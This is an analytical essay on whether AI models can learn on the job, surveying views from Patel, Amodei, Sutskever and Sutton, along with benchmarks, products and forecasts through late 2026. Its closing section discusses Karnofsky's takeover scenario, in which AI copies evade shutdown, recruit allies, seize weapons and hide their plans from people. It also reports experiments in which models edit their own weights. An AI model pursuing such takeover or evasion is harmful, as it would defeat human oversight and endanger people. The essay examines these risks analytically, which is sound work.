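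One answer is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agreed for common tools such as browsers, but he thought people underestimate how many job skills are specific to one company. Another answer is that the companies only need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve continual learning for them. Patel replied that a researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the companies must expect their models to keep needing such training. He also found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build one. This second argument seems weaker, since a system can speed up research into an ability it doesn't have.

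Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different explanation in early 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from maths contests to code and now to many kinds of task. Practising with Excel would then be part of a broad range of training that helps the model cope with software it has never used.

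Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that companies train models on many skills because that is how models get good at picking up new ones from their context. It would help to know how much practice on some office tasks improves a model at others it never practised, but neither man gave a figure.

Patel's clearest example is a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily learn to classify the images. Patel didn't dispute that, but he objected that nobody would build a separate training process for every small task in every lab, when each lab prepares slides its own way.

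Suppose, to use invented figures, that the task takes ten minutes a day from a biologist who costs $60 an hour. That is $10 a day, or $2,500 over 250 working days. If an engineer's time to build the classifier costs $5,000, it takes two years to pay for itself, and by then the lab may prepare its slides differently. A new colleague could learn the task in an hour. But if a coding agent could build the same classifier overnight for $50, it would pay for itself in a week, though the biologist would still have to label the examples. So Patel's argument depends on the price of a training process, which should fall as coding agents improve.

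### Do people simply learn better?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the lack of weight updates. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn, because they can already tell when they are driving badly.

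Evolution may explain some of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. But maths and programming are recent inventions, so Sutskever doesn't think evolution can explain why people learn them so efficiently too. He infers that people have a better method of learning than AI models do.

If Sutskever is right, a reliable way to update weights after release wouldn't be enough. An assistant that kept every correction but generalised badly might need the solicitor to correct it separately for each type of letter. Sutskever also thinks the idea of AGI has misled people, because humans don't know how to do every job and rely on continual learning instead. He would rather build something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old and send it out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

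Amodei concedes it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no person sees trillions of words, but he guesses that this doesn't matter. A network starts with random weights, while a brain starts with an evolved structure, so he places training somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning. He thinks a trained model reading a firm's files should be compared to a graduate starting work there.

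That is a fairer comparison, though it doesn't address Sutskever's point about what each does with a new example. In Continual Learning Bench, strong models persisted in early mistakes and overreacted to one round of sales figures, which looks like the weakness he described. Without a human comparison, it's hard to say how much better people would have done.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, takes the most radical position. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025) that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said that they have no goal and get no feedback in normal use on whether they said the right thing, so they have nothing to learn from.

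Patel replied that reinforcement learning does give models goals, such as solving a maths problem, and that one model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He asked why such a model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that it could in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it, and others overtake them with methods that rely on computation and experience. His argument is a prediction about how researchers behave, and it doesn't show that a language model would fail as a starting point.

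Sutton gave a better argument in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and his Oak Lab co-founder. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed's example was a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Developers could simulate training data for it, but they would first need experts who knew what realistic data looked like.

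The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers build those simulations and correct them whenever they don't match real roads, so people are still doing the learning.

The hypothesis fits the solicitor's case well, because no training data can include next year's clients. But it only shows that a system must learn something after its release, and the system could do that through text. When the interviewer mentioned memory features and in-context learning, Sutton answered that the weights never change. He didn't explain in that interview why learning has to happen in the weights.

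### Is code a special case?

Amodei's main evidence that text can be enough comes from programming. He said that Claude Code's lack of experience at a user's company isn't among the top complaints about it. A new programmer might need six months to understand a codebase, while the model reads it into its context and starts work.

Patel answered that code is a special case because the codebase already serves as an external memory, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei pointed out that if reading the codebase gives the model what a person would have learned on the job, then context has replaced on-the-job learning, at least in coding.

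They are both right about code. It is less clear how much of the knowledge in other jobs is written down, or could be. Even a codebase leaves things out, as Patel found when Claude Code reversed the improvement. GitHub's agents also did better with notes, which suggests that the code lacked some of the information they needed and that short notes could supply part of it.

Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked about his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei expected a future system to do that job by using a computer as a person would. It would look through old interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought the obstacle was reliable computer use. He recalled that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a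 quarter.

Patel said that wouldn't be enough. Choosing clips from a transcript needs no computer skills, and he still had no way to help a model get better at it.

### Large effects without learning on the job

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the June essay with *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, but expected models at roughly their 2025 level to transform the economy anyway. He thought companies would find work that suited the models and reorganise around it, instead of giving up when a model didn't fit a job designed for a person.

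Suppose ten editors spend 70% of their time on work that a model can do, and checking the model's output takes a tenth as long as doing the work. The remaining 30% needs three people and the checking needs 0.7 of a person, so four editors could do the work of ten. The model would have learned nothing about the company, but the four editors would supply what it didn't know. If the model could do only 30% of the work, the team would need eight people, a cut of 20%, which is close to Patel's guess of less than a quarter. Much of this disagreement may therefore be about the share of tasks that models can do well enough without experience.

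Mowshowitz also thought Patel hadn't tried hard enough. If a model writes well after seeing a few paragraphs in Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and put them in the context every time. If Claude Code forgets why an improvement matters, a comment in the code can explain it. Mowshowitz didn't accept the saxophone comparison either. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, have it build its own tools, and send the same "student" back in the same state as often as needed.

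He added that employers spend far more on training people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency, which the public has to subsidise. He thought Claude's estimate was plausible that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of that learning done on the job. Patel's hundred hours on his tools is small by comparison. The criticism is fair, but it also supports part of Patel's case, because the editor does most of the work of improving, whereas Mowshowitz's remedies leave that work to Patel.

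Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the problem of continual learning is a distraction. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he says that if companies keep scaling their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

Patel doubts that scaling is so dependable. When companies made the first stage of training bigger, results improved along a clear trend over many orders of magnitude. He knows of no such public trend for reinforcement learning, and he cites Toby Ord's estimate that a gain the size of a new GPT generation would take about a million times as much of it. Amodei reports that scores on contests and many other tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. Ord's estimate is compatible with that trend, because a steady rise on a logarithmic scale requires multiplying the training for each equal gain.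 If ten times the training adds ten points, the next ten points need another tenfold increase.

Scaling also can't give a model facts that didn't exist when it was trained. If the solicitor's firm changes its deadline next month, a bigger model will still need to be given the new one. So Lambert's claim is most plausible for whole systems, in which a stronger model makes better use of its context and notes.

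### Can notes and long context grow into a substitute?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post that falls between the two camps, accepts that systems need to learn in use but expects longer contexts, better summaries and good documentation to be enough for most practical purposes. It argues that people have to move what they learn into long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once. A model can hold several novels and search a library of files in seconds. Long-term memory would matter much less to a person whose working memory never filled up.

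On this view, notes work badly now because models aren't good at writing or using them, and training could change that. The post sketches a method in which the model writes notes after finishing a task, and new instances then attempt other tasks with those notes in their context. The model's reward depends on all the scores, minus a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The author had not tried the method.

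One reader of Patel's December essay suggested that an organisation of agents could do the learning. The agents might notice that they are bad at some skill, build practice environments for it, train in them and update the shared model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The reader gave winning a war as an exception, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The solicitor's clients are a milder exception, because ten thousand copies could learn how people usually react to bad news, but only one or two will ever deal with a particular client.

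Amodei and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give very different estimates of how much experience fits into a context window. Amodei says a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, because a person would need days or weeks to read that much. Epoch AI calculates that a million tokens of screenshots covers at most half an hour of computer work, too little for an agent to pick up much unwritten knowledge.

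Both can be right, because text takes far fewer tokens than screenshots. A million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, but only half an hour of screenshots. Six months in a job is about 1,000 hours, which would come to 2 billion tokens as screenshots. That is 2,000 times the size of the window, and processing it once would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. The substitute therefore works only if software can reduce the experience to text without losing what matters.

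Longer windows would help. Patel complained that windows had hardly grown since GPT-4 Turbo reached 128,000 tokens, and that people saw quality fall as the context filled. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on long contexts and have enough chip memory to run them. Growth has been uneven. GPT-6 Astra's window is eight times the size of GPT-4 Turbo's, but about half that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that was already old by the start of 2026.

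### The record of 2026: capability

In the 2026 interview, Sutton said it was strange to think anyone could get PhD-level expertise from something that had stopped learning. AI results in mathematics are the hardest evidence for him to explain. The notable result in 2025 was a gold-medal score in a contest for school pupils, and in 2026 it was OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

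Software and research followed the same trend. In mid-2025, Greenblatt's agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours. By early 2026, Amodei said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, and by that summer Asawa and colleagues found that pass-or-fail scores on their type of bug-fixing task were already saturated. Amodei estimated that coding models sped up his company's work as a whole by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He has an incentive to give a high estimate, but this one is modest.

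No known case of models updating their weights from use explains these gains. Even Cursor credits Composer's biggest improvements to ordinary training. So the strong claim that models can't get much more capable without continual learning looks wrong for software and mathematics.

Sutton has a partial defence. He had told Patel that maths is different, because a proof is a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world. Programming shares some of this advantage, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. A bottleneck can also slow progress without stopping it. The same models might have advanced faster if they had also learned from their work, but we can't tell from the record whether they would have.

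Patel's view has held up better in 2026 than Sutton's, because Patel never predicted that capabilities would stall. In December 2025 he wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists expected, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expected.

### The record of 2026: economic use

Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, with another few billion in January 2026. Businesses clearly get value from models that don't learn on the job. Patel compares such figures with the more than $50 trillion that the world pays in wages each year. Ten billion dollars is 0.02% of $50 trillion. He argues that if models were really like people on a server, companies would already spend trillions on them.

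Amodei blames most of the delay on diffusion, the time a new technology takes to spread. A large company has to get legal and security approval, persuade its managers and plan how thousands of developers will start using the tool. Patel calls this an excuse. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI should be easier to bring in than a person because it can read a firm's messages and files in minutes.

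Amodei observes that start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do, although they all get the same model. Patel's argument doesn't explain this difference, since the model's lack of learning can't be the reason for it. But fast adoption by programmers fits Patel's view that code is special, so we can't infer much about other jobs from the revenue figures.

People can also adopt AI tools without becoming more productive. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on software projects they knew well. They believed that AI tools had made them faster, but they were about 20% slower. Amodei replied that at Anthropic the gains were unmistakable. The tools in the study are now long out of date, but it is still a reason to be cautious about impressions of productivity, including Amodei's and Patel's. The developers also had a familiarity with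 the projects that the models lacked.

The lack of continual learning hasn't been a bottleneck for economic use in general, but it may well be one in jobs where a model's first attempt is mediocre and nobody can write down why.

### The record of 2026: replacing a particular worker

Evidence on such jobs is scarce, and much of it is anecdotal. Patel's account is the most detailed. He rated models at five out of ten on his podcast tasks in June 2025 and about seven out of ten at choosing clips in early 2026, when he was still hiring people. If the two scores are comparable, the models improved by about two points without learning from him, because AI companies released better ones. A person in the job might have gone from five to nine in the same months.

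Patel's tasks are a hard case for the middle position, but perhaps not an impossible one. A three-hour interview at 150 words a minute is 27,000 words, or about 36,000 tokens. The transcripts before and after editing would take 72,000 tokens together, so a million-token window could hold about 13 such pairs. An editor on a weekly show would see 26 in six months, so the window could hold half of them in full, or well-chosen excerpts from all of them. Patel hasn't reported trying this. Even if it worked for transcripts, it wouldn't carry over to video, where a million tokens cover much less material.

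Robots are even further away. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the study in which networks lost their ability to learn, told Transformer that people who post about AI tend to think only of language models, while many academics also have robots in mind. A robot can encounter far more situations than a text-only model, and much of what it needs to know is hard to put into words.

The memory tests from 2026 don't settle the question. They use simulated customers, databases and short sequences of tasks with clear scores, which jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge seldom have. A better test would give a new employee and an agent the same job for six months, with the same feedback from the same manager, and ask customers to judge the work without knowing who had done it. The agent could keep any notes and examples. If its work was no better in the sixth month than in the first week, while the employee's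 had improved, Patel would be right about that job.

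## How soon might continual learning be solved?

Patel would probably consider continual learning solved if an agent improved as much over six months as a new employee does. Other people use "solved" for much less, or for something different, so two forecasters can give dates years apart without disagreeing. Nearly all of them mean one of four things by it.

The least demanding version is reliable notes. The solicitor's assistant would write down what it learns, and its later letters would get better and hardly ever worse, while its weights stayed the same. Agents in the 2026 tests usually did better with a record of their work, but the record sometimes misled them, so the notes aren't reliable yet.

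A more ambitious goal is private weights, where a developer updates the weights for one customer without harming the model. The assistant would have to know the 21-day rule with an empty context. It would also have to do everything else as well as before, including refusing harmful requests. Dennis and colleagues got good results on the first requirement with their nightly adapters, but they didn't test the second.

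Patel's own standard is an AI that knows a job as well as a person who has done it for six months. The standard concerns only results, so the AI could keep that knowledge in its weights, in notes or in a very long context.

The last is live shared weights, where one set of weights learns from all its users as they work. If a solicitor in Leeds corrected the assistant, it would draft better letters in Bristol within an hour, without revealing anything about the Leeds firm's clients. This is Hinton's claim, read as a claim about deployed models.

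A system could reach one of the harder goals and miss an easier one. Cursor already retrains the single set of weights behind its Composer model on users' reactions every five hours, yet Composer doesn't learn about a company the way a colleague does. An agent with excellent notes might pass for a colleague with six months on the job even if its weights never change.

### The forecasts

Patel gave the clearest date in his June 2025 essay. He put even odds on an AI being able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. His example was a video editor with six months' experience. He put the same example to Amodei in the February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei guessed one to two years, maybe one to three, and called this a 50/50 hunch. They were answering the same question, and their estimates differ by three to five years.

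Amodei also said in the interview that there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. This is a looser claim, because one of the ideas he mentioned was to make the context longer, which would leave the weights fixed and keep each customer's lessons in that customer's text. His forecast is therefore much weaker than a prediction of shared weights that update during use.

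The publication Transformer collected other predictions in January 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during the year, which could describe any of the four versions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he had listed continual learning among the things that agents lacked and guessed that fixing them all would take about a decade. Both estimates could be right if nobody yet knows what those papers should contain.

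In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. In January 2027, OpenBrain is training its model Agent-2 continually, updating the weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. Copies of the model share these updates, but only inside one laboratory, and the model learns mostly from practice tasks.

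| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Version | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A leading company updates its best model's weights every day | Live shared weights, inside the company | January 2027 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns on the job as easily as a person | Six-month colleague | 2032 |
| Amodei | August 2025 | The problem is "not as difficult as it seems" | Not stated | No date |
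| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix what agents lack, including continual learning | Roughly the six-month colleague | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Five to 20 years to a system that learns as well as a person | Six-month colleague, in any job | 2030–2045 |
| Patel | December 2025 | AI companies will probably release something they call continual learning | Any | End of 2026 |
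| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years | Six-month colleague | 2030–2035 |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Solved "in a satisfying way" | Not stated | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "A good chance" of solving it in a year or two | Possibly just a longer context | February 2027 to February 2028 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Even odds on matching a video editor six months into the job | Six-month colleague | February 2027 to February 2029 |

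Forecasting sites don't help much in estimating when continual learning will be solved. Metaculus has well-known questions on when general AI will arrive, but they depend on single tasks such as passing a long conversation test or assembling a model car. A system could do all of these without learning anything from one month to the next.

### Which forecasts have come true?

Douglas's forecast expires at the end of December 2026, and it looks wrong for any form of continual learning that updates a model's weights. Anthropic, his employer, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November under its usual policy of fixed weights. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists that month's other big releases as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. None of the three companies has said that its new models learn from their users.

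If reliable notes count as continual learning, Douglas has a better case. The best evidence for his view is probably Meta's Muse Wonder. The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) reports that the model came out on 12 October with a feature called active memory. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it can carry information across "days, weeks, months" so users don't have to explain themselves again. According to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*, the larger version scored 0.86 out of 1 on Meta's internal recall tests. Improving later work is harder than recall, and nobody outside Meta seems to have published a test of whether active memory does it.

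Patel's forecast about labels is half right. Companies did release products that count as progress toward continual learning, but the big ones mostly marketed them as "memory", and Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning.

The forecast in *AI 2027* is due in a month. Cursor already updates the weights of its Composer model more than once a day, so the schedule is technically possible, but Composer isn't the most capable model in the world and it learns from customers. If a leading company were updating an unreleased model this often, outsiders might not know.

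Amodei's forecasts aren't due until February 2027 at the earliest. Longer context, the route he described in most detail, had made little visible progress by the autumn. He was already talking about a million tokens in February, and GPT-6 Astra's window is about that size. His August 2025 remark gave no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast. He said Anthropic had "some evidence" for it, and Transformer reports that people online wondered whether the company's researchers knew something that others didn't. Sixteen months later, that evidence hadn't led to a Claude whose weights learn from use.

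Even an ordinary model upgrade can make a model worse at some things. In *AI #197*, in early December, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is one user's opinion of one model, but nightly updates to private weights would leave far less time to catch such losses.

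### What the companies are building

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, has attracted the most excitement. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported on 26 August that SSI investor Gavin Baker expected a first model by early the following week. The article said the model could apparently update its weights as it read a document, and had avoided the loss of knowledge and of safety training that spoiled earlier attempts. Sutskever said nothing, and by early December SSI did not appear to have launched anything.

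Even if the model exists, the rumour is weak evidence that continual learning will be solved soon. Globes relied on unnamed experts and on a Toronto researcher who praised a model on social media without saying whose it was. Test-time training already updates a small model's weights as it processes text, so it matters more whether SSI's model would keep the changes afterwards, and for which users.

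Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab wants to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, which resets little-used units. His claim goes beyond the published experiments by Dohare and colleagues, which dealt with loss of plasticity, a different problem.

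Other companies sell tools that let customers do the training themselves. Thinking Machines offers Tinker, a platform for fine-tuning models. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) describes Mind Lab, a Chinese team that entered the field with its own model in September and wants to make training a model as simple as using one. If such tools become cheap and automatic, they could lead to customers having private weights. For now, someone at the customer's firm still has to choose the data and decide whether the result is good.

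Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026), cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 AI laboratories founded in a two-year period, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% of them, or ten at most, had released a commercial product. Only some of them work on continual learning, and it's hard to learn much from their silence about progress, because a company close to a breakthrough and one that is stuck both have reasons to keep quiet.

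### Do the pieces already exist?

Researchers call it an overhang when the parts of a new ability already exist and only need to be combined at scale. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that continual learning is in this position. It says language models already have excellent memory in both their weights and their context, and Google's Titans and HOPE designs show that a model can connect the two while it reads. But the largest Titans model tested had only 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, and the largest HOPE model had only 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion. Nobody knows how these designs would perform with a frontier company's resources.

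The essay cites reinforcement learning as a precedent. After companies applied it to language models on a large scale in late 2024, the length of tasks that models could complete began doubling every four to five months instead of about every seven. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the change. Continual learning might bring a similar jump, because agents currently lose so much information to compaction on long tasks.

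According to the essay, separate weights for each user would be expensive to run, so the first uses will probably be updates that a company calculates once and shares with many users, such as recent news. Versions for single firms, trained on their code, documents and messages, might come next. The nightly training that Dennis and colleagues tried would cost about $1,250 per person over 250 working nights, but it would be worth $20,000 if it saved even a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year.

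The main objection is that results from small models often don't carry over to large ones. Chris Paxton, a roboticist, said HOPE was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", Transformer reports. A model with a trillion weights would be about 770 times the size of the largest HOPE. A 2021 study is also discouraging. Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer, the standard design of language models, under the same conditions and found that most made no meaningful difference.

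Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that HOPE's designers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He objected that people still feed the model neat batches of data, whereas a system that learned like a person would have to collect data from its own experience and work out what problem it was facing. It isn't clear that bigger models would fix that. Ali Behrouz, who led the work on HOPE, said that what he had presented might be enough, but that he doubted it.

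A reader of the essay suggested that continual learning is held back by a lack of suitable training data. Companies train models on long documents such as books and PDFs, which seldom show somebody failing at a task, getting feedback and doing better the next time. A design like Titans might already be able to learn from experience, but it isn't trained to do so. Tandon and colleagues' results with meta-learning support this. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers could help fill this gap by collecting records of long jobs, if the customers agreed.

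Two years of further work have done little to support the idea of an overhang. Titans appeared on the last day of 2024, and according to the essay, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, mentioned it as something Google could use in later Gemini models. Google has since released the Gemini 4 family without announcing that it uses Titans or anything similar. It may still use similar parts, since companies rarely publish their designs. But Google could easily advertise a model that kept what it learned after a conversation ended, and competitors would have noticed.

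Lambert makes a separate bet, that scaling up today's designs will produce human-like learning as a by-product. Sutskever disagrees. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he thinks that making models another hundred times bigger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do. He also has a commercial interest in this view, because his company depends on it being true.

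### Would automated research shorten the wait?

Most of these forecasts assume that people do the research. If AI systems did much of it, the dates could be earlier. In February, Amodei expected Anthropic's speed-up from coding models, then 15% to 20%, to keep rising, perhaps to 40%. If private weights would take six years without a speed-up, they would take five years with a 20% speed-up and about four years and three months with a 40% speed-up.

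Larger gains are limited by the work that agents can't speed up. If a third of those six years is spent waiting for training runs and long tests, the research will take at least two years, however fast the agents think and write code. Continual learning may be harder to speed up than most subjects because researchers have to measure change over a long period. Agents can run a hundred tests at once, but testing how well a model learns a job over six months still takes six months unless researchers simulate the job, and a simulated manager is a poor judge of unwritten knowledge.

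There is some evidence that AI systems can now edit model weights directly. In a blog post of 2 November, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators described having GPT-6 Astra repair a small language model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had a known bug, so most of the gain probably came from uncovering ability it already had. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says he thinks Astra could do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If he is right, AI may not be able to solve continual learning this way, because nobody has yet produced a solution for it to copy.

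Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that a 27-billion-weight model had edited its own weights. The model received graded answers to maths problems and could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its score on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

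Each session also restarted from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated. It is remarkable that a model improved itself by 6.6 points once, but continual learning requires many edits that build on one another, without the damage that long series of updates have caused in other experiments.

Frontier models have also done excellent research without learning on the job. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This weakens Patel's argument that a system without a child's ability to learn couldn't discover how to build a system that has it. However, research on continual learning has to rely on slow, noisy experiments rather than the exact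 checking available in mathematics.

Anthropic seems to expect a faster pace. In the prospectus for its share sale, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz reported in early November. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weaker evidence than the same statement in a research paper would be. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz wrote that AI researchers better than any human might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

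If automation speeds up progress, it should help most with making notes reliable. An agent can write a note, start a fresh instance on a similar task and see within minutes whether the note helped. Updates to private weights take longer to check because the whole model needs testing after each one. An AI that learns on the job over six months, as a colleague would, takes the longest to check.

Companies may also decide to wait. Amodei argued through the autumn that the industry should pace the development of its most powerful models, and in early December he set out what he wants from legislation. Continuously updating weights shared across copies would be the hardest form of continual learning to fit into such rules, because outside evaluators could not keep up with the updates.

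## What does the case for catastrophic AI risk lose if copies do not learn in use?

It may be years before copies of a released frontier model learn from one another's work through their weights. This matters because some arguments for catastrophic risk hold that even AI of roughly human ability could overpower humanity, thanks to advantages that only digital minds have, such as sharing what they learn. The phrase "sharing what they learn" covers five different claims. The table separates them and shows how three arguments depend on them.

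| Claim | True now? | Hinton's argument | Karnofsky's argument | Patel's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer can run a trained skill in as many copies as the hardware allows | Yes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Copies pool what they learn during training | Yes | Needed | Useful for building the model | Useful for building the model |
| Lessons from use reach the next version | Partly, and they lose most of their detail | Helpful | Not needed | Could replace live learning, but more slowly |
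| Copies share lessons and plans as text | Yes, where someone sets it up | Not needed | Needed for coordination | Not enough |
| Copies learn live from one another's work through the weights | Not in the main assistants | Needed only for learning from experience | Not needed | Needed for the fast version |

### Hinton and the advantage of digital minds

Copies do pool what they learn in training, so Hinton's argument still explains why a new model knows about more subjects than any person does. It also applies to later models, which developers can train on more material.

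Without live learning, though, the gap between models and people doesn't widen every day through work. Between releases, instances can pass on lessons only as text. The worry that a model already knows more medicine than any one doctor still stands, but companies haven't yet built an AI doctor that gets better with every patient.

### Karnofsky and the number of copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based his argument on how many AI systems there could be. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he set aside why AI systems might turn against people and asked whether they could win if they did. He assumed a system that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and nothing more.

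Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that training this system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run each copy more cheaply, so their number could reach billions. Karnofsky argued that such a population could recruit human allies, move to servers that nobody could shut down, and build or seize weapons.

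Karnofsky suggests that these copies could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, which wouldn't require them to learn from one another through their weights. Agents that share notes can already do something similar.

Fixed weights even make his numbers easier to reach, because copies with the same weights can share hardware. If each copy also had to train itself as it worked, the same computers could run fewer copies: 150 million instead of 300 million, for example, if the training took as much computation as the work.

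But the argument does depend on learning in a less obvious way. A person who works remotely for a year gets better at the job, learns whom to trust, and changes course when a plan fails. Copies that can't do these things aren't the workers Karnofsky assumed, and 300 million of them might be more like 300 million people in their first week. They would be at a disadvantage against human opponents who adapted. To follow a plan for months, they would also have to keep it in notes and messages, which people could read unless the copies hid them.

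The argument is weaker if copies do not learn in use, but it is not defeated. Copies that know every branch of science could do a lot of damage in a week, even if they were as inexperienced as new employees. They also might not stay inexperienced. Karnofsky expects them to do research, so copies that controlled enough computers could train a successor on what they had learned.

Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI will probably fully automate AI research before it can match the best people at learning on the job. He expects AI systems to make up for learning little from each example by using far more data and computation, and by learning a skill once and then using it in many copies.

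### Patel and one model in every job

Patel's argument depends much more on live learning. In the June essay, he imagined companies across the economy using copies of an AI that could learn on the job as well as people can. If the copies combined what they learned, one AI would be learning to do every job. He thought it "might functionally become a superintelligence" quite quickly, even if researchers made no further improvements to its algorithms. No copy would need to learn faster than a good employee, because the danger or benefit would come from one model having the skills of millions of specialists.

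The updates don't have to be instant for this to work. In his December 2025 essay, Patel passed on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model that absorbs it in batches. If those batches went into each new release, the lessons would take months to spread instead of hours, but one model would still learn every job.

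The delay between use and retraining matters less than the loss of detail. A hive mind would need to learn from the job itself, but developers can't train on most conversations about skilled paid work, and they often reduce the rest to scores.

Patel himself doubts that the first company to solve continual learning would get far ahead of the others. He expects an early, limited version that competitors would copy and improve. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably not see anything important that the others had missed.

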